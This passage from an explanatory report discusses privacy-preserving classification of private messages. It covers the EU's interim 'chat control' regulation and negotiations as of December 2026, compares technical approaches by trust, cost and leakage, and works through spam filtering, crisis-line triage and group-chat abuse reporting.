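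Arguments that rely on shared control are also much stronger for known images than for text. Several groups can each check that a code came from a confirmed picture, but nobody can check that way the millions of weights in a language model that judges whether a chat looks like grooming. Errors are also a bigger problem for text. Suppose 1 in a million messages is part of a grooming attempt, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a billion messages, it would find 900 and raise about a million false alarms.

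### European law in December 2026

The European Union's ePrivacy directive makes private messages confidential. A temporary 2021 law let providers scan them for child sexual abuse anyway, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026. In July the European Parliament considered a replacement. TechSpot's *The EU just revived a law that lets Meta and Google scan* reports that 314 members voted against it and 276 for it, but rejecting it required 361 votes. The title of the European Parliament's press release *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) indicates that the Parliament narrowed the exemption the same day. The member states completed the adoption on 23 July, according to a record of the Council of the EU (2026).

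The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), permits scanning but doesn't require it, and applies until 3 April 2028. It covers webmail and messaging apps but not audio or ordinary SMS, which depends on phone numbers. It allows scanning only to find, report and remove child sexual abuse material and to find and report attempts to solicit children. It gives providers no new right to look for spam, hate speech or anything else.

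The regulation also excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out checking a message on the phone just before the app encrypts it.

Under the law, technology that scans text must be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse. An ordinary classifier on a provider's server receives the whole text, so this condition only makes sense as a limit on what the software infers, not on what the company could read. A protocol that hides the text would meet it more literally. The law also requires the least intrusive technology, but judges this by the state of the art in the industry, so as long as no messenger uses secure inference, a provider can probably argue that it needn't either.

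A person has to confirm suspected grooming or a previously unknown image before a provider reports it, so somebody reads the flagged messages however well the classifier protects the others. Providers must delete the data within 12 months and publish their error rates every year. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, Reuter (2026) names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan voluntarily.

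The European Commission proposed a permanent law in 2022, and it is still under negotiation. The proposal covered encrypted messages, but by June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally removed them. According to a German diplomatic cable from November, described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, at least nine governments want providers to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval.

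At the start of December the German bar association warned that a new proposal from Ireland, which chaired the governments' side, would drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. It said this could lead to scanning on phones, Reuter reports. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament and a leading opponent of the law, writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament, calls for a permanent law that leaves no "blind spots" for offenders in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*.

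Breyer (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* that the talks on 8 December ended without agreement. The governments wanted to make the temporary scanning permanent, and the Parliament refused. The interim regulation therefore remains in force.

### Trust, cost and leaks side by side

| Option | Whom the client trusts | Cost | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the phone | The maker of the app | Memory and battery; the provider's model is exposed | Whatever the client reports |
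| Sealed hardware | The chip maker, the people guarding the server, and whoever checked the software | Slightly more than an unprotected service | Time and size of each request; everything, if the enclave fails |
| Names removed | The provider | Up to about 5 points of accuracy | The rest of the text, and often the author |
| Noise added to the text | The provider, unless ε is small | 8 to 21 points of accuracy in the hate-speech tests | Depends on ε |
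| Cryptography | The mathematics, and any helper not to collude | Under a second for word lists; half a minute or far more for language models | The label, and the time and size of each request |

The table lists the app's maker only in the first row, but the client depends on the maker in all five. The three cases below show how to use the rest of the table to choose an approach.

### An SMS spam filter

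Phone companies can read ordinary text messages, so a protected filter can only keep the text from one more company. The protocol specified earlier, which uses a secret lexicon of 700 words, would send roughly 150 kilobytes for most messages, or 7.5 megabytes a day for someone who gets 50 texts, not counting any protection against clients that cheat.

On the phone, the same lexicon and weights take up a few kilobytes, and scoring a message takes less than a thousandth of a second and needs no connection. The only drawback is that the lexicon and weights are no longer secret. Hiding them would only delay each new trick by days, because spammers can find a wording that gets through using the labels alone.

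So the filter should run on the phone, with a new model every week or so. Lists of scam numbers and links can run to millions of entries and change hourly, so for those the phone can use an encrypted lookup like the ones caller-ID apps already use. This choice would change for a provider whose model is much better than any it is willing to publish, since the extra data would then be a small drawback.

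### Triage for a crisis line

A crisis line wants to answer the most urgent texters first. Its counsellors will read every message anyway, so the text needs to be hidden only from the company that supplies the classifier. People contact the line by ordinary text message, usually without installing anything, so the classifier can't run on their phones.

Altering the text is a poor fit. A method that loses 8 points of accuracy on hate speech could easily miss someone in danger, and the supplier could still recognise some of the writers after names were removed. Running a BERT-sized model on secret shares would take about half a minute per message. That is more than eight hours of computing for 1,000 first messages a day, and on a busy evening messages would have to wait to be classified.

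The charity can avoid all of this by training an openly available model on its own past conversations and running it on its own server. It then both holds the message and owns the model. If it has nobody to maintain a server, the next best choice is sealed hardware running independently checked software. The charity would then have to accept that a determined operator might defeat the hardware's protection.

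Suppose 30 of the 1,000 messages are urgent, and the model catches 27 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 76 people then move to the front of the queue. The three it missed wait a little longer than they would without the model, behind 49 people who didn't need to go first. That is acceptable if the label only changes the order and the line has enough staff to keep the ordinary queue moving. Because counsellors read every conversation, they will find the three, and the charity can measure how often the model misses someone.

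A small helpline may have too few messages to train a good model. Several helplines could train a model together by federated learning, in which each keeps its messages and shares only changes to the model, with noise added to protect the people in the training data. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Hate Speech Detection*, de Souza Bueno Júnior, Ye and colleagues found that this worked adequately for languages with little data, but that participants with fewer than 20 sentences struggled because of too much noise.

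### Abuse in an encrypted group chat

In an end-to-end encrypted group of 200 people, the provider can't read the messages, but every member's phone can. Deciding who should receive the classifier's label is hard. If the phones sent it to the provider, that would be client-side scanning, and the EU's interim regulation gives no legal protection for this, even when the target is child abuse material.

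The classifiers also make too many mistakes to be used for automatic reports. The detectors that Meisenbacher and colleagues trained wrongly flagged, on average across authors, about 8% of harmless Reddit comments and 16% of harmless tweets. In a group that exchanges 300 harmless messages a day, an 8% rate would produce 24 false alarms daily. The rate also varied widely between authors, so the same few people could be wrongly accused repeatedly because of how they write.

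The better design is for each recipient's phone to check incoming messages and hide suspicious ones until the recipient taps to see them. Recipients have no reason to cheat, whereas a sender could switch off a check on their own phone. An administrator's phone could also check messages and suggest which to remove. When somebody wants the provider to act, they report the message.

The provider then needs to know that the report is genuine. Facebook Messenger introduced message franking for this purpose in 2016. The sender's phone publishes a commitment to each message, like the provider's commitment to its model described earlier, and puts the random number used to make it inside the encrypted message. The provider stamps the commitment with the sender and the time, but cannot read the message unless a recipient reports it. To report it, the recipient sends the provider the text, the random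 number and the stamp, and the provider checks that they match.

This protects people from abuse that they don't want to see. It does nothing about a group whose members all want to share abuse material, because none of them will report it. That is the strongest argument for making phones report on their owners. A scanner that did this would probably catch careless offenders, who may be numerous, but those who take precautions could install a modified app without it, and everyone else would still be scanned. A messaging company that accepts this argument should at least limit the scanner to known images, which outsiders can check. For text, neither the model nor its alarms are reliable enough, so the label should stay with the recipient.
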